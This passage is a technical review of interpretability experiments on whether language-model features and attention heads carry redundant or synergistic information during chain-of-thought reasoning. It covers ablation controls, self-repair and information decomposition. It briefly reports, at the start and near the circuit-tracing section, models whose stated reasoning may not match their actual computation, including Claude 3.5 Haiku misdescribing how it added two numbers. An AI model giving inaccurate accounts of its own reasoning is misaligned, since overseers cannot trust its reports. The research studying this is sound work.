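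One GSM8K problem asks what percentage of a dance class takes hip-hop. Gemma-2-9B correctly answered 60 in both runs, and removing the shared features lowered the probability by at most 0.07 at the layers reported. Wang and colleagues treat a low Δp as a possible sign that the written reasoning is a rationalisation. It could equally mean that the model was unsure to begin with, or that other features or earlier tokens also carried the information it needed.

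### Matching the controls

To check that the loss was specific to shared features, Wang and colleagues removed random features that were active in only one of the runs. In one control, they drew these features from either run, and in another, only from the direct-answer run. In a third, they also tried to match the length of the subtracted vector. The average losses ranged from 0.01 to 0.20, which they describe as close to zero.

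The controls were supposed to remove as many features as the shared set contains, but the comparison is uneven because in 12 of the 20 model and dataset combinations, the direct-answer run has fewer unshared features than shared ones on average. For example, Llama on ARC-Easy averages 13.5 shared features and 5.2 unshared ones. Removing random unshared features there caused a drop of 0.195, more than half the 0.371 drop from removing the shared set, and a larger drop per feature removed.

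Matching the length has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues compare the two runs by the cosine between their lists of feature strengths, which averages 0.91 for Llama on LogiQA. Only shared features contribute to its numerator, so they must account for at least 0.91², or about 83%, of the squared strength in each run. If the features' directions are roughly at right angles, all the unshared features together produce a vector less than half as long as the shared one, so no selection of them could match its length.

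Shared features are therefore also the strong features, at least in this case. That would explain why removing the same number of the strongest features had nearly the same effect as removing the shared set (0.68 against 0.64 for Qwen3-8B on LogiQA). In a few other combinations, removing the strongest features had a slightly smaller effect than removing the shared set. The two sets presumably overlap heavily, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a feature matters because both runs use it or because it is strong.

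*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used a better control. For each set of selected features, it removed 20 other sets of the same size, with similar activation frequency and average strength, for comparison. On one task, jointly removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. So a small set of features can matter for reasons other than its size and activation strength.

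Another check by Wang and colleagues suggests how precise the measurements are. In the direct-answer run, they removed features that were active only in the CoT run. Those features have a strength of zero in the direct-answer run, so according to the formula, removing them changes nothing and the loss should be exactly zero. The reported averages range from 0.008 to 0.096, so the code must also change something else, perhaps by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. This unexpected loss is too small to explain the main losses, but it is as large as many of the control results.

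### When the probability has no room to fall

If the unshared features were backups for the shared ones, removing both should reduce performance more than removing the shared ones alone. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the shared set along with up to an equal number of unshared features. They call the additional effect negligible and conclude that the shared set is complete.

The additional effects range from 0.006 to 0.12. The paper reports them as negative numbers without defining the sign, but they are most likely further losses, because removing the shared set alone produced on average 91% of the loss from removing every active feature. For Qwen3-8B on LogiQA, the further loss is small, at 0.03 on top of 0.64. For Llama, it is 0.07 on top of 0.15. Removing unshared features alone in the control also produced a loss of 0.07, so the effects of the two groups look roughly additive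 in Llama.

A small further loss is informative only if the answer's probability could still fall substantially. On ARC-Easy, the median Δp for both Qwen3 models was 1.00 after rounding, so in at least half of the measurements, removing the shared features cut the answer's probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Because of this floor effect, removing more features could not have revealed a backup in those cases. Wang and colleagues cite the 91% figure as evidence that floor effects are negligible, but a floor effect would also push that figure towards 100%.

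Measuring the loss in log-probability would help when the answer is already unlikely. If a further removal takes an answer from 1% to 0.01%, its probability falls by less than 0.01, but its log-probability falls by 4.6. Log-probability still levels off near its maximum, so Heimersheim and Nanda also describe the logit difference, the gap between the answer's logit and that of an alternative, which can keep changing in both directions. The choice of measure can change which parts of a model seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, and the last token of the subject's name seemed more important when the effect was measured in probability than in logit difference.

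Floor effects may also help explain why the overlap between the runs predicted the loss so poorly. Wang and colleagues split questions at the median cosine similarity and at the median Δp. A question with above-median similarity had a 54% chance of an above-median loss, a lift of 1.08 over the base rate. Across models and datasets, the lift ranged from 0.94 to 1.19. They suggest that redundant pathways are one reason similar activations can have little causal effect. But where the median loss is 1.00, the split separates answers that lost almost everything from answers that lost very slightly more, a difference that no measure of overlap could predict well.

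### Removing parts of the shared set

Wang and colleagues tested whether the loss came from generic features that respond to almost any multiple-choice question. They separated the features that appeared in the shared set for more than 90% of questions from the rest, then removed each group alone and both together. They did not test individual shared features against one another.

Those three measurements give the interaction, which equals the loss from removing one group, plus the loss from removing the other, minus the loss from removing both. In the opening section's table, this again gives −2 for the redundant pair (0 + 0 − 2), 0 for the additive pair and +2 for the synergistic pair.

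| Model and dataset | Common features removed | Other shared features removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, ARC-Easy | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.88 | +0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LogiQA | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ARC-Easy | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OpenbookQA | −0.07 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

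Across the 15 combinations tested, the interaction ranges from −0.07 to +0.56 and is negative in only three, so there is little sign that common and less common features substitute for each other. In Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Easy, removing either group alone eliminates most of the answer's probability. If the groups were redundant, most of that probability would remain after removing only one.

The positive values are weaker evidence of synergy, because they can also arise when the probability gets close to zero and can't fall much further. Suppose an answer starts at 90% and removing either group of features lowers its log-odds by 4. Removing one group takes the probability to 14%, a loss of 0.76, and removing both takes it to 0.3%, a loss of 0.90. The interaction is +0.62 in probability, although the two effects are exactly additive in log-odds. The effects of removing Gemma-2-9B's features could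 well be additive in log-odds too. Either group could still contain many redundant copies.

A test of sufficiency gives more evidence about individual features. Wang and colleagues set the direct-answer activation to zero and then restored only some of the features. Restoring the shared set recovered 95% to 123% of the lost probability. They also restored a random set of the same size 20 times per question, drawing each set from all the features active in the direct-answer run. The results for LogiQA vary widely between models.

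| Model | Share of active features restored | Probability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 7% |

If the features contributed equally and additively to the probability, the two columns would match, but in Llama the recovery is well above the share of features restored. If any single feature were indispensable, a random set would miss it about a quarter of the time, and the recovery would be at most about 75%. So the answer doesn't seem to depend on any single feature, as redundancy predicts. But features that are additive in logits could give the same result, because probability levels off near its maximum. Later layers might also recover some information from earlier tokens, which the experiment left intact.

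The Qwen3 models are close to the opposite extreme. In these models, random sets contain more than half of the shared features on average but recover almost nothing. This can't happen if any few features are enough. A single indispensable feature wouldn't explain it either, since a random set would include that feature 55% to 61% of the time. But if several features were all necessary, random sets would rarely include every one. With a 55% chance for each, five features would all be present in 5% of the sets. The result therefore fits synergistic encoding, in which the answer needs several features together. Alternatively, an activation missing nearly half of its features may be so unusual that the later layers can't process it, whatever those features represent.

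The models also use different SAEs, which may explain part of the difference between Llama and Qwen3. Still, when Wang and colleagues used an SAE with half as many active features for Qwen3-1.7B, the average Δp on LogiQA only changed from 0.511 to 0.512. They did not repeat the test with random sets using the other SAEs.

### Loss at different layers

In the Qwen3 models, removing the shared features causes a large loss at almost every layer. On LogiQA, Qwen3-1.7B has a dip at layers 12 to 14 and Qwen3-8B at layers 6 to 8, but both are fairly stable elsewhere. In Llama, the loss is concentrated at layers 18 to 20 and 23 to 25, and adjacent layers can differ by as much as 0.3. Wang and colleagues call the Qwen3 pattern distributed and the Llama pattern localised. They suggest that distributed models may be more robust to disruption at any single layer, and predict that pruning or editing a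 few layers will harm localised models more.

Removing features at one layer at a time reduced Qwen3-8B's performance on LogiQA by an average of 0.64. A model that loses this much from a disruption at almost any layer isn't robust to single-layer disruption. If different layers held redundant copies of the information, removing the features at one layer would have little effect. A more natural explanation is that the residual stream carries the same information from layer to layer, so removing it at any layer keeps it from reaching later ones. An effect can therefore be spread over many layers without any redundancy between them.

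Llama's small losses at some layers are more ambiguous. The answer may also be encoded elsewhere, or the shared features may miss the relevant content. Each layer has its own SAE, and subtracting features leaves in place whatever that SAE fails to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues report reconstruction quality only for Qwen3-1.7B on LogiQA, where the SAEs miss 1% to 18% of the variance, depending on the layer. Some of Llama's jumps between adjacent layers could therefore come from differences between SAEs.

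### Suppressing features during written reasoning

The experiments so far changed an activation at the answer position. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* intervened throughout the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. This model normally writes its reasoning in a marked block before giving a solution, but in the no-thinking mode the experimenters kept that block empty.

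They trained a separate SAE for each mode on activations from layer 13. Each SAE has 65,536 features and keeps the 20 strongest at each token. They then ranked features by total activation over all tokens and compared the top 20 from each mode on competition problems at three difficulty levels. In thinking mode, feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on the easiest problems and all 100 on the hardest. In no-thinking mode, the leading feature accounted for 37 on the easiest and all 100 on the hardest.

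The paper calls feature 4416 a "reasoning monitor" because it responds strongly to phrases such as "let's see" and to intermediate calculations. But words that mark reasoning, such as "therefore" or "step", made up only 6% to 7% of the tokens that activated the top 20 thinking features. The paper doesn't report whether feature 4416 would pass Ma and colleagues' test of inserting typical words into other text.

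The experimenters suppressed thinking mode's three strongest features, one at a time, while the model was writing its reasoning, to test whether thinking mode needs them.

| Change after suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "wait", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| LaTeX expressions per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Final answers still in a box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
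| Length of output | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* interprets the extra length as compensation by a model that has lost a feature it needs and keeps writing without making progress. The paper also links reasoning to formatting and describes CoT as a "low-redundancy" system.

### Breakage, compensation and redundancy

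If removing one feature causes a large loss, the remaining features don't fully replace it, so the feature isn't redundant for whatever the experimenters measured. Here, they measured formatting, length and wording but reported no accuracy, so the results don't show whether the model could still solve the problems.

Even the formatting damage is uncertain, because longer outputs lower the density of anything counted per 1,000 tokens. Suppose the model normally writes 50 LaTeX expressions per 1,000 tokens, and suppression adds text but leaves the number of LaTeX expressions unchanged. The reported increases in length would then lower the density by 41, 40 and 26 for the three features. The actual falls were 40, 35 and 30. The paper doesn't report the normal density, but if it is near 50, the extra text could account for most of the apparent loss of LaTeX.

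The missing boxes could have a similar cause. A boxed answer usually comes at the end of the solution, after the reasoning block. If a suppressed model never finishes reasoning, or reaches its output limit, it won't produce a box even if it can still format one.

The lower share of distinct words doesn't prove that the longer text is empty either, since any text repeats more words as it grows. Suppressing feature 28634 made the output about 5.5 times as long and reduced the share of distinct words to 37% of its normal value. These averages imply that the number of distinct words roughly doubled. With feature 4416 suppressed, it roughly tripled. Some of the additional text could therefore be useful.

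The claim of low redundancy therefore depends on whether the longer output compensates for the suppressed feature. If the model still reaches the right answer by a longer route, other features can do the suppressed feature's job less efficiently, which counts as redundancy for solving the problem. If the model loops until it reaches the length limit, the extra text isn't useful compensation, and low redundancy becomes more plausible. Measuring accuracy would distinguish these cases.

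The experiment also doesn't control for general disruption to the model. The three features were the most active of 65,536, and feature 4416's average strength was around 75 in an SAE that keeps only 20 features per token. Suppressing such a strong feature at every token could disrupt the model regardless of what the feature represents. Removing other features of similar strength and frequency, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, would test this. Running the SAE without suppressing anything would also test it, because *Thinking vs. NoThinking* doesn't explain how it rebuilds the activation after changing a feature. Chen and colleagues' experiment lacks this baseline too.

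The opposite effects on phrases such as "wait" suggest that features 28634 and 4416 have different functions, although dilution could contribute to the decrease for 4416. But this doesn't show how their effects on the answer combine. The experimenters never suppressed two features together. They also tested four suppression strengths but didn't state which one produced the published table.

The conclusion may apply only to the features tested. A model might have a few strong features that nothing can replace and thousands of weaker ones that largely duplicate each other.

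### Why random features worked in one study and not in another

The removal results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that inserting random CoT features often helped more than inserting the top-ranked ones, but the three studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Thinking vs. NoThinking* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Insertion | Removal of a whole set | Suppression of single features |
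| Position | Last token of the prompt | Answer position | Every token of the reasoning |
| Layer | 2 | Each layer in turn | 13 |
| Models | Pythia-70M and 2.8B | Llama, Gemma-2 and Qwen3, 1.7B to 9B | R1-trained Qwen, 7B |
| Dictionary | One SAE per prompt type | One SAE for both runs | One SAE per mode |
| Task | GSM8K | GSM8K and multiple choice | Competition maths |
| Measure | Log-probability of the correct answer | Probability of the model's own answer | Formatting, length and wording |
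| Random control | All features, or all active ones | Features active in only one run | None |

The difference in random controls could by itself explain much of the apparent conflict. Wang and colleagues' main controls exclude the shared features, which are mostly the strong ones, while Chen and colleagues' random sets can include them. The fairer comparison is with the random sets that Wang and colleagues drew from all active features and restored. On some of the same questions, these sets recovered more than 90% of the lost probability in Llama and almost nothing in Qwen3. So changing the model and its SAE was enough to reverse the result, even though the method, task and type of intervention stayed the same.

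The effects of insertion and removal also depend on different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simple model in which several components add up to a score that determines the output. Inserting a component from another run changes the score in proportion to the difference between the component's strengths in the two runs. Removing it changes the score in proportion to its strength in the run being altered. Without further assumptions, the size of one quantity doesn't limit the size of the other.

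Suppose a feature has a strength of 0 in the direct-answer run and 3 in the CoT run. Inserting it into the direct-answer run may have a large effect, but there is nothing there to remove. If another feature has a strength of 5 in both runs, removing it may matter a great deal, but inserting it changes nothing. Chen and colleagues' top-ranked features tend to be like the first, while Wang and colleagues' shared set can include features like the second, so the two experiments may have tested largely different features.

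Redundant features could produce both the large loss in Wang and colleagues' main experiment and the successful random insertions. Removing a complete set of copies would cause such a loss.

The choice of scale can also hide agreement. Direct answers on GSM8K probably start with low probabilities, so effects that are large on Chen and colleagues' measure could go undetected on Wang and colleagues' measure.

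Depth is a less convincing explanation. In both Gemma models, the loss on GSM8K was largest at layer 1, even though an intervention at layer 2 might seem too early to matter much for reasoning. Features that early probably describe the prompt's last few tokens, so removing them may deprive the model of basic information about its input.

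## Attention heads, parallel pathways and self-repair

SAE features describe what an activation contains but not how the information got there. To trace its path, researchers often study attention heads, which carry information between token positions. Heads matter especially for CoT because a model uses attention to read its own written reasoning. Tracing them has shown that several heads can supply the same word by different routes. Researchers have a harder time telling whether the model needs all of those routes, because later layers often compensate when a head is removed.

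### What a head does

Each layer contains several heads, which work side by side. When the model processes a token, each head gives a weight aⱼ to that token and to every earlier one, then adds a mixture of their contents to the residual stream:

output = Σ aⱼWxⱼ, summed over the positions j so far

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and W is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. The weights add up to 1. In the triangle problem from the opening section, a model that has written "13" and must now add the sides might use a head that puts most of its weight on the "13" and copies that number to the current position.

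Researchers commonly measure an attention head's contribution in two ways. Its *direct effect* is the amount its output adds to the answer's logit when converted straight into logits, skipping the later layers. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when researchers replace the head's output and rerun the rest of the model, so it includes how the later layers respond.

Patching measures a component's total effect on the model's prediction. Dutta, Singh and colleagues illustrate this in *How to think step-by-step* (2024) with the prompt "John and Mary went to the park. John passed the bottle to", which a model should continue with "Mary". Changing "Mary" to "Anne" in the prompt makes the model predict "Anne". The experimenters then rerun the changed prompt with one component's output copied from the original run. If the prediction returns to "Mary", that component carries the name.

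### Parallel pathways in written reasoning

Dutta and colleagues used these tools to study how Llama-2 7B, which has 1,024 heads, writes a chain of thought. Their questions came from PrOntoQA, a dataset about invented creatures, so the model couldn't rely on memorised facts. In a typical question, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model must decide whether Max is bright. After six worked examples, the model writes out the steps: Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses, Max is a tumpus, and so on.

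The experimenters divided this text into ten subtasks of three kinds: choosing which statement to write next, copying the rest of a statement, and inferring a new one. The heads they had identified for inference worked on all ten subtasks, although they had expected each kind to have its own heads. Keeping 361 to 549 heads, depending on the subtask, preserved 88% to 100% of the model's correct predictions. The other heads may have been irrelevant to the task or may have duplicated heads that were kept.

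They then converted each remaining head's output into its most likely token to find the heads that wrote the correct next word. Every subtask had several such heads, nearly all of them from about layer 16 of 32 upward. They traced backwards from each one by checking which positions it attended to and which earlier heads had written the information there.

The routes led back to three sources: the question, the reasoning written so far, and the worked examples. Suppose the model has written "Max is a lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a" and needs "tumpus" next. That word appears in both the question and the reasoning so far, and different heads retrieved it from each. The inference steps relied more on the written reasoning, while most of the copying relied on the question. Some heads retrieved the word from the worked examples, where it played a different role, but fewer did so as the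 reasoning progressed.

Dutta and colleagues found evidence that chain-of-thought reasoning involves several routes to the same word, but it doesn't show how the routes' effects combine. They deliberately traced the routes without switching any off, because switching one off can activate others. So they couldn't test whether one route is enough or whether the model needs them all.

Whether two heads appear redundant or synergistic could also vary from question to question. Suppose each head adds 3 to the logit of the correct word. If that logit starts 1 below the highest logit among the other words, either head alone is enough to put it ahead. If it starts 4 below, it takes both heads. The heads' effects on the logit are additive in both cases, but a researcher who counts correct answers will find redundancy in the first case and synergy in the second.

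Later papers still cite the finding but state it more strongly. *Opening the Black Box* and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) both describe a model that tries to solve the problem directly from the question while also following the steps, and say the two approaches converge in later layers. The tracing supports parallel routes, but it is weaker evidence for a shortcut, because each route leads to the next word of the reasoning. A head that copies "tumpus" from the question may be carrying out a step instead of skipping it.

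### Self-repair

Self-repair is the reason for not switching heads off. When experimenters remove one component, later ones partly make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

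Researchers had suggested that models learn self-repair from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads and to ordinary text. In Pythia-1B and several other models, removing a head often lowered the right token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. They define the difference as

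self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the model's prediction.

Self-repair can make a heavily used head look unimportant. In the hypothetical example below, A is the main head for an answer, B is a later head that can take over from A, and C is a minor head that nothing can replace.

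| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | C adds | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 | – |
| A | 0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Ranking by loss puts C above A, although A contributes four times as much in the intact model. Removing A and B together shows that this ranking is misleading, because the loss is 2.2, far more than the sum of the separate losses, 0.4 and 0.2. The interaction is 0.4 + 0.2 − 2.2 = −1.6, and B makes up for A by the same amount, 1.6.

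However, self-repair doesn't always mean that the model holds a second copy of the information. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The interaction between the two is 0.3 − 1 − 0 = −0.7, but nothing has replaced the missing component. Kim and Park warn that this kind of suppression can be mistaken for redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found both mechanisms. Later attention layers contributed more after removals in early layers, while weaker suppression by the multilayer perceptrons accounted for almost all of the response by layer 23.

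Normalisation is another cause. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the vector by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and the contributions of all the other components grow. The change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling by 2% offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other head has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

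The size of this distortion depends on how the head is removed. Setting a head's output to zero can change the length of the residual stream vector more than replacing the output with an average or with the head's output on other text. Dutta and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero disrupted Llama-2 so much that they used averages instead.

Some heads may have no backup. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that self-repair doesn't seem to occur for *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Dutta and colleagues think that similar heads perform much of the computation in their task. If both are right, removal experiments on those heads might be more reliable than Dutta and colleagues feared. But neither study of self-repair involved written reasoning, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether self-repair also affects features.

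### Patching heads along the reasoning

Removing a group of heads together reduces the risk that one will compensate for the loss of another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) removed a group of heads that they had first selected by insertion. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 short arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP benchmark.

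Their two prompts match each other more closely than those of Chen and colleagues. Each contains one solved example of the same type of arithmetic, with the phrase "The answer is", but only the CoT example includes the steps. For every head and every token of the model's written reasoning, the experimenters took that head's output at that token and inserted it into the same head in the direct-answer run, just after "The answer is".

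They measured the result in two ways. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with those in the CoT run. It is 0 when they match and at most 0.693, and it averaged 0.387 before any insertion. The margin recovery ratio looks only at the right answer's lead over its closest rival:

ratio = (lead after insertion − lead in direct run) / (lead in CoT run − lead in direct run)

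Inserting one head at a time made no meaningful difference, so Dura and colleagues grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, took the three best heads for each group, and inserted all of these heads together. This moved the output substantially towards the CoT run and restored part of the right answer's lead.

They describe the joint effect as synergistic, but additive effects could look the same. If 20 heads each closed 3% of the gap, no single head would stand out, and together they would close 60%. Comparing the sum of the single-head recovery ratios with the joint ratio would distinguish the two cases. The next section covers synergy scores for heads, which use information theory to address the same question. The failure of single heads does count against the simplest form of redundancy, in which any one head is enough.

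Dura and colleagues also ran two controls. When they inserted activations from the reasoning for a different problem, the output still moved towards the CoT run, but less. When they inserted random activations, the improvement disappeared. Some of the useful signal is therefore specific to the problem, and some transfers between problems. The part that transfers may concern the form of the answer more than the calculation.

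The removal experiments set the selected heads to zero. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 32, converted from the published percentages. Where there are two numbers, the first is for heads selected by divergence and the second for heads selected by margin recovery.

| Heads removed | Equation only | Direct answer | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected with the same problem's reasoning | 3, 3 | 4, 3 | 0, 2 |
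| Selected with another problem's reasoning | 2, 6 | 2, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Selected with random activations | 6, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 9 |
| Drawn at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

In the first column, the model sees only a bare equation such as "14 + 312 =", and its accuracy falls from 34.38% to 9.38%, or from 11 correct answers to 3. With only 32 problems, each answer changes accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 53% for 11 correct answers and about 2% to 25% for 3.

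A sample of this size can establish only large differences. With CoT, the model solved 12 problems after randomly chosen heads were removed and none after the heads selected by divergence were removed. If the two removals were equally harmful, the chance that all 12 differences would go the same way would be about 1 in 2,000. The selected heads therefore matter more than typical heads.

The comparison with heads selected using random activations, which respond strongly to disturbance regardless of its content, is less clear. When heads were selected by divergence, removing these heads left 4 correct answers, compared with none for the main selection. A difference of 4 in the same direction would occur by chance 1 time in 8. When heads were selected by margin, the counts were 9 and 2 respectively, which is more suggestive. For bare equations and direct answers, removing heads selected with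 random activations did about as much damage as removing the others. Dura and colleagues attribute this partly to the small sample and to taking only three heads per group.

The fall to zero may also exaggerate how much these heads contribute to the reasoning. In the CoT condition, the experimenters removed heads while the model wrote every token, so early errors could spread through the rest of the solution. Even removing randomly chosen heads eliminated 9 of the model's 21 correct answers. Some outputs lost the phrase "The answer is", copied material from the worked example or corrupted numbers. A model can fail in these ways because it no longer writes coherent text, even if it still has the information it needs.

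Removing the same heads also affected bare equations and direct answers, so the heads are not specific to CoT. Dura and colleagues therefore describe them as supporting reasoning alongside other functions. They removed the heads only as a group, so the experiment does not show how the heads' contributions combine.

### Two circuits that work without written reasoning

Researchers can judge how routes combine more easily when they can identify what each one contributes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give two examples from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's multilayer perceptrons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced how these features influenced one another and the output. They then changed groups of features in the original model to check the main links.

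The routes that Lindsey and colleagues trace consist of features rather than heads. Their method copies the original model's attention weights and treats them as fixed, so it can't trace a feature that works by changing where a head attends. They say that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes.

In the first example, the model adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the sum as "near 92". Another finds that the last digit is 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The two results combine to give 95.

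These routes are complementary because each excludes answers that the other allows. Suppose the model starts with the numbers from 0 to 99 as equally likely answers. The size route narrows them to the ten from 88 to 97, which raises the probability of 95 from 1% to 10%. The last-digit route alone also raises it to 10%, by leaving the ten numbers that end in 5. Only 95 satisfies both, so together the routes raise its probability to 100%. Each route alone increases the natural log-probability of 95 by 2.3, and both together increase it by 4.6, so their effects are additive in log-probability but synergistic in probability.

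An intervention supports the claim that the last-digit route carries separate information. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model completes an academic citation whose journal volume is 36. The starting year is 1959, so the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the experimenters replaced this feature with one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

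The second example is two-step factual recall, in which the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One route goes from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with the request for a capital to reach Austin. A more direct route runs in parallel, as if the model had also learned to associate the prompt with the answer.

The two routes are partly redundant because both support Austin. Within the stepwise route, though, the parts are complementary, since "Texas" and "capital" each supply something the other lacks. When the experimenters suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for producing a capital, it named something other than a capital. Whether components are redundant or complementary therefore depends on which ones a researcher compares.

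The degree of overlap is uncertain. Replacing the features for Texas with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the direct route wasn't strong enough to keep the answer at Austin. But this intervention also promoted a rival answer. To test whether the direct route is sufficient, an experimenter would have to remove the Texas step without substituting another state. Suppressing Dallas can't test this if both routes start from it. Lindsey and colleagues' suppression also went further than removal, because they set features to negative multiples of their original strengths.

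In both examples, the model answers immediately, with no written reasoning. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is not what the tracing found. These examples show that parallel routes and intermediate steps can exist without CoT, so finding them in a CoT run doesn't mean the prompt created them. If the model first wrote "Dallas is in Texas", later heads could also copy "Texas" from the text, which would add another route to Austin. Heads in Llama-2 collect words from earlier reasoning in a similar way.

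## Measuring redundancy and synergy with information theory

Researchers can also look for redundancy and synergy without intervening on the model, by recording its activity and measuring how well its parts predict something separately and together. Several groups have found signs of synergy between attention heads in the middle layers this way. However, the measured amounts of redundancy and synergy depend on which formula is used, and the recordings leave out most of what a head contributes to a reasoning step.

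### Splitting information into parts

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. H(Y | X) is the average entropy of Y that remains once X is known. X provides 1 bit about the toss if it is an exact copy of Y, and 0 bits if it is independent of Y.

With two sources, X₁ and X₂, the total alone doesn't show whether they provide the same information. Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010 to separate the possibilities. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give the equations for two sources, which amount to:

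I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

R is the redundant information, which either source provides on its own. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to the first and second source, respectively. S is the synergistic information, which only the two together provide.

Suppose Y is a coin toss and both sources are copies of it. Each provides 1 bit and the pair also provides 1 bit, so R = 1 and the other parts are 0. Now suppose the sources are two separate tosses and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing only one source doesn't help predict Y, so each provides 0 bits. Together they determine Y, so S = 1.

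Subtracting the last two equations from the first gives

S − R = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

This has the same form as the interaction between two features, with information in place of the gain in log-probability. It is −1 for the copies and +1 for the exclusive-or. But it gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy. Finding the separate amounts means solving three equations with four unknowns, which requires an extra formula for one of the unknowns.

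### When the result depends on the formula

A common choice is the minimum-mutual-information rule:

R = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are again two separate tosses, but Y now consists of both results. Each source provides 1 bit about Y, and the two together provide 2. The minimum rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Yet the sources have nothing in common, and each is informative without the other. The rule gives this result because it compares only how much information each source provides, not what that information is about.

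*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses a formula from Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) that avoids this. The unique information in X₁ is the least information about the target that X₁ adds to X₂ across all joint distributions that preserve the relationship between each source and the target. In the example, Y determines both sources, so only one distribution qualifies, and X₁ has 1 bit of unique information.

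| Target | Bits from X₁ | Bits from X₂ | Bits from both | Minimum rule | Bertschinger's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss, with both sources as copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 redundant | 1 redundant |
| Exclusive-or of two tosses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 synergistic | 1 synergistic |
| Both of two separate tosses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 redundant, 1 synergistic | 1 unique to each |

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the minimum rule can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources. They describe it as the standard choice for normally distributed variables and an upper limit on redundancy for others. They also point out that some properties researchers want from a formula are incompatible, so no formula is best for every purpose.

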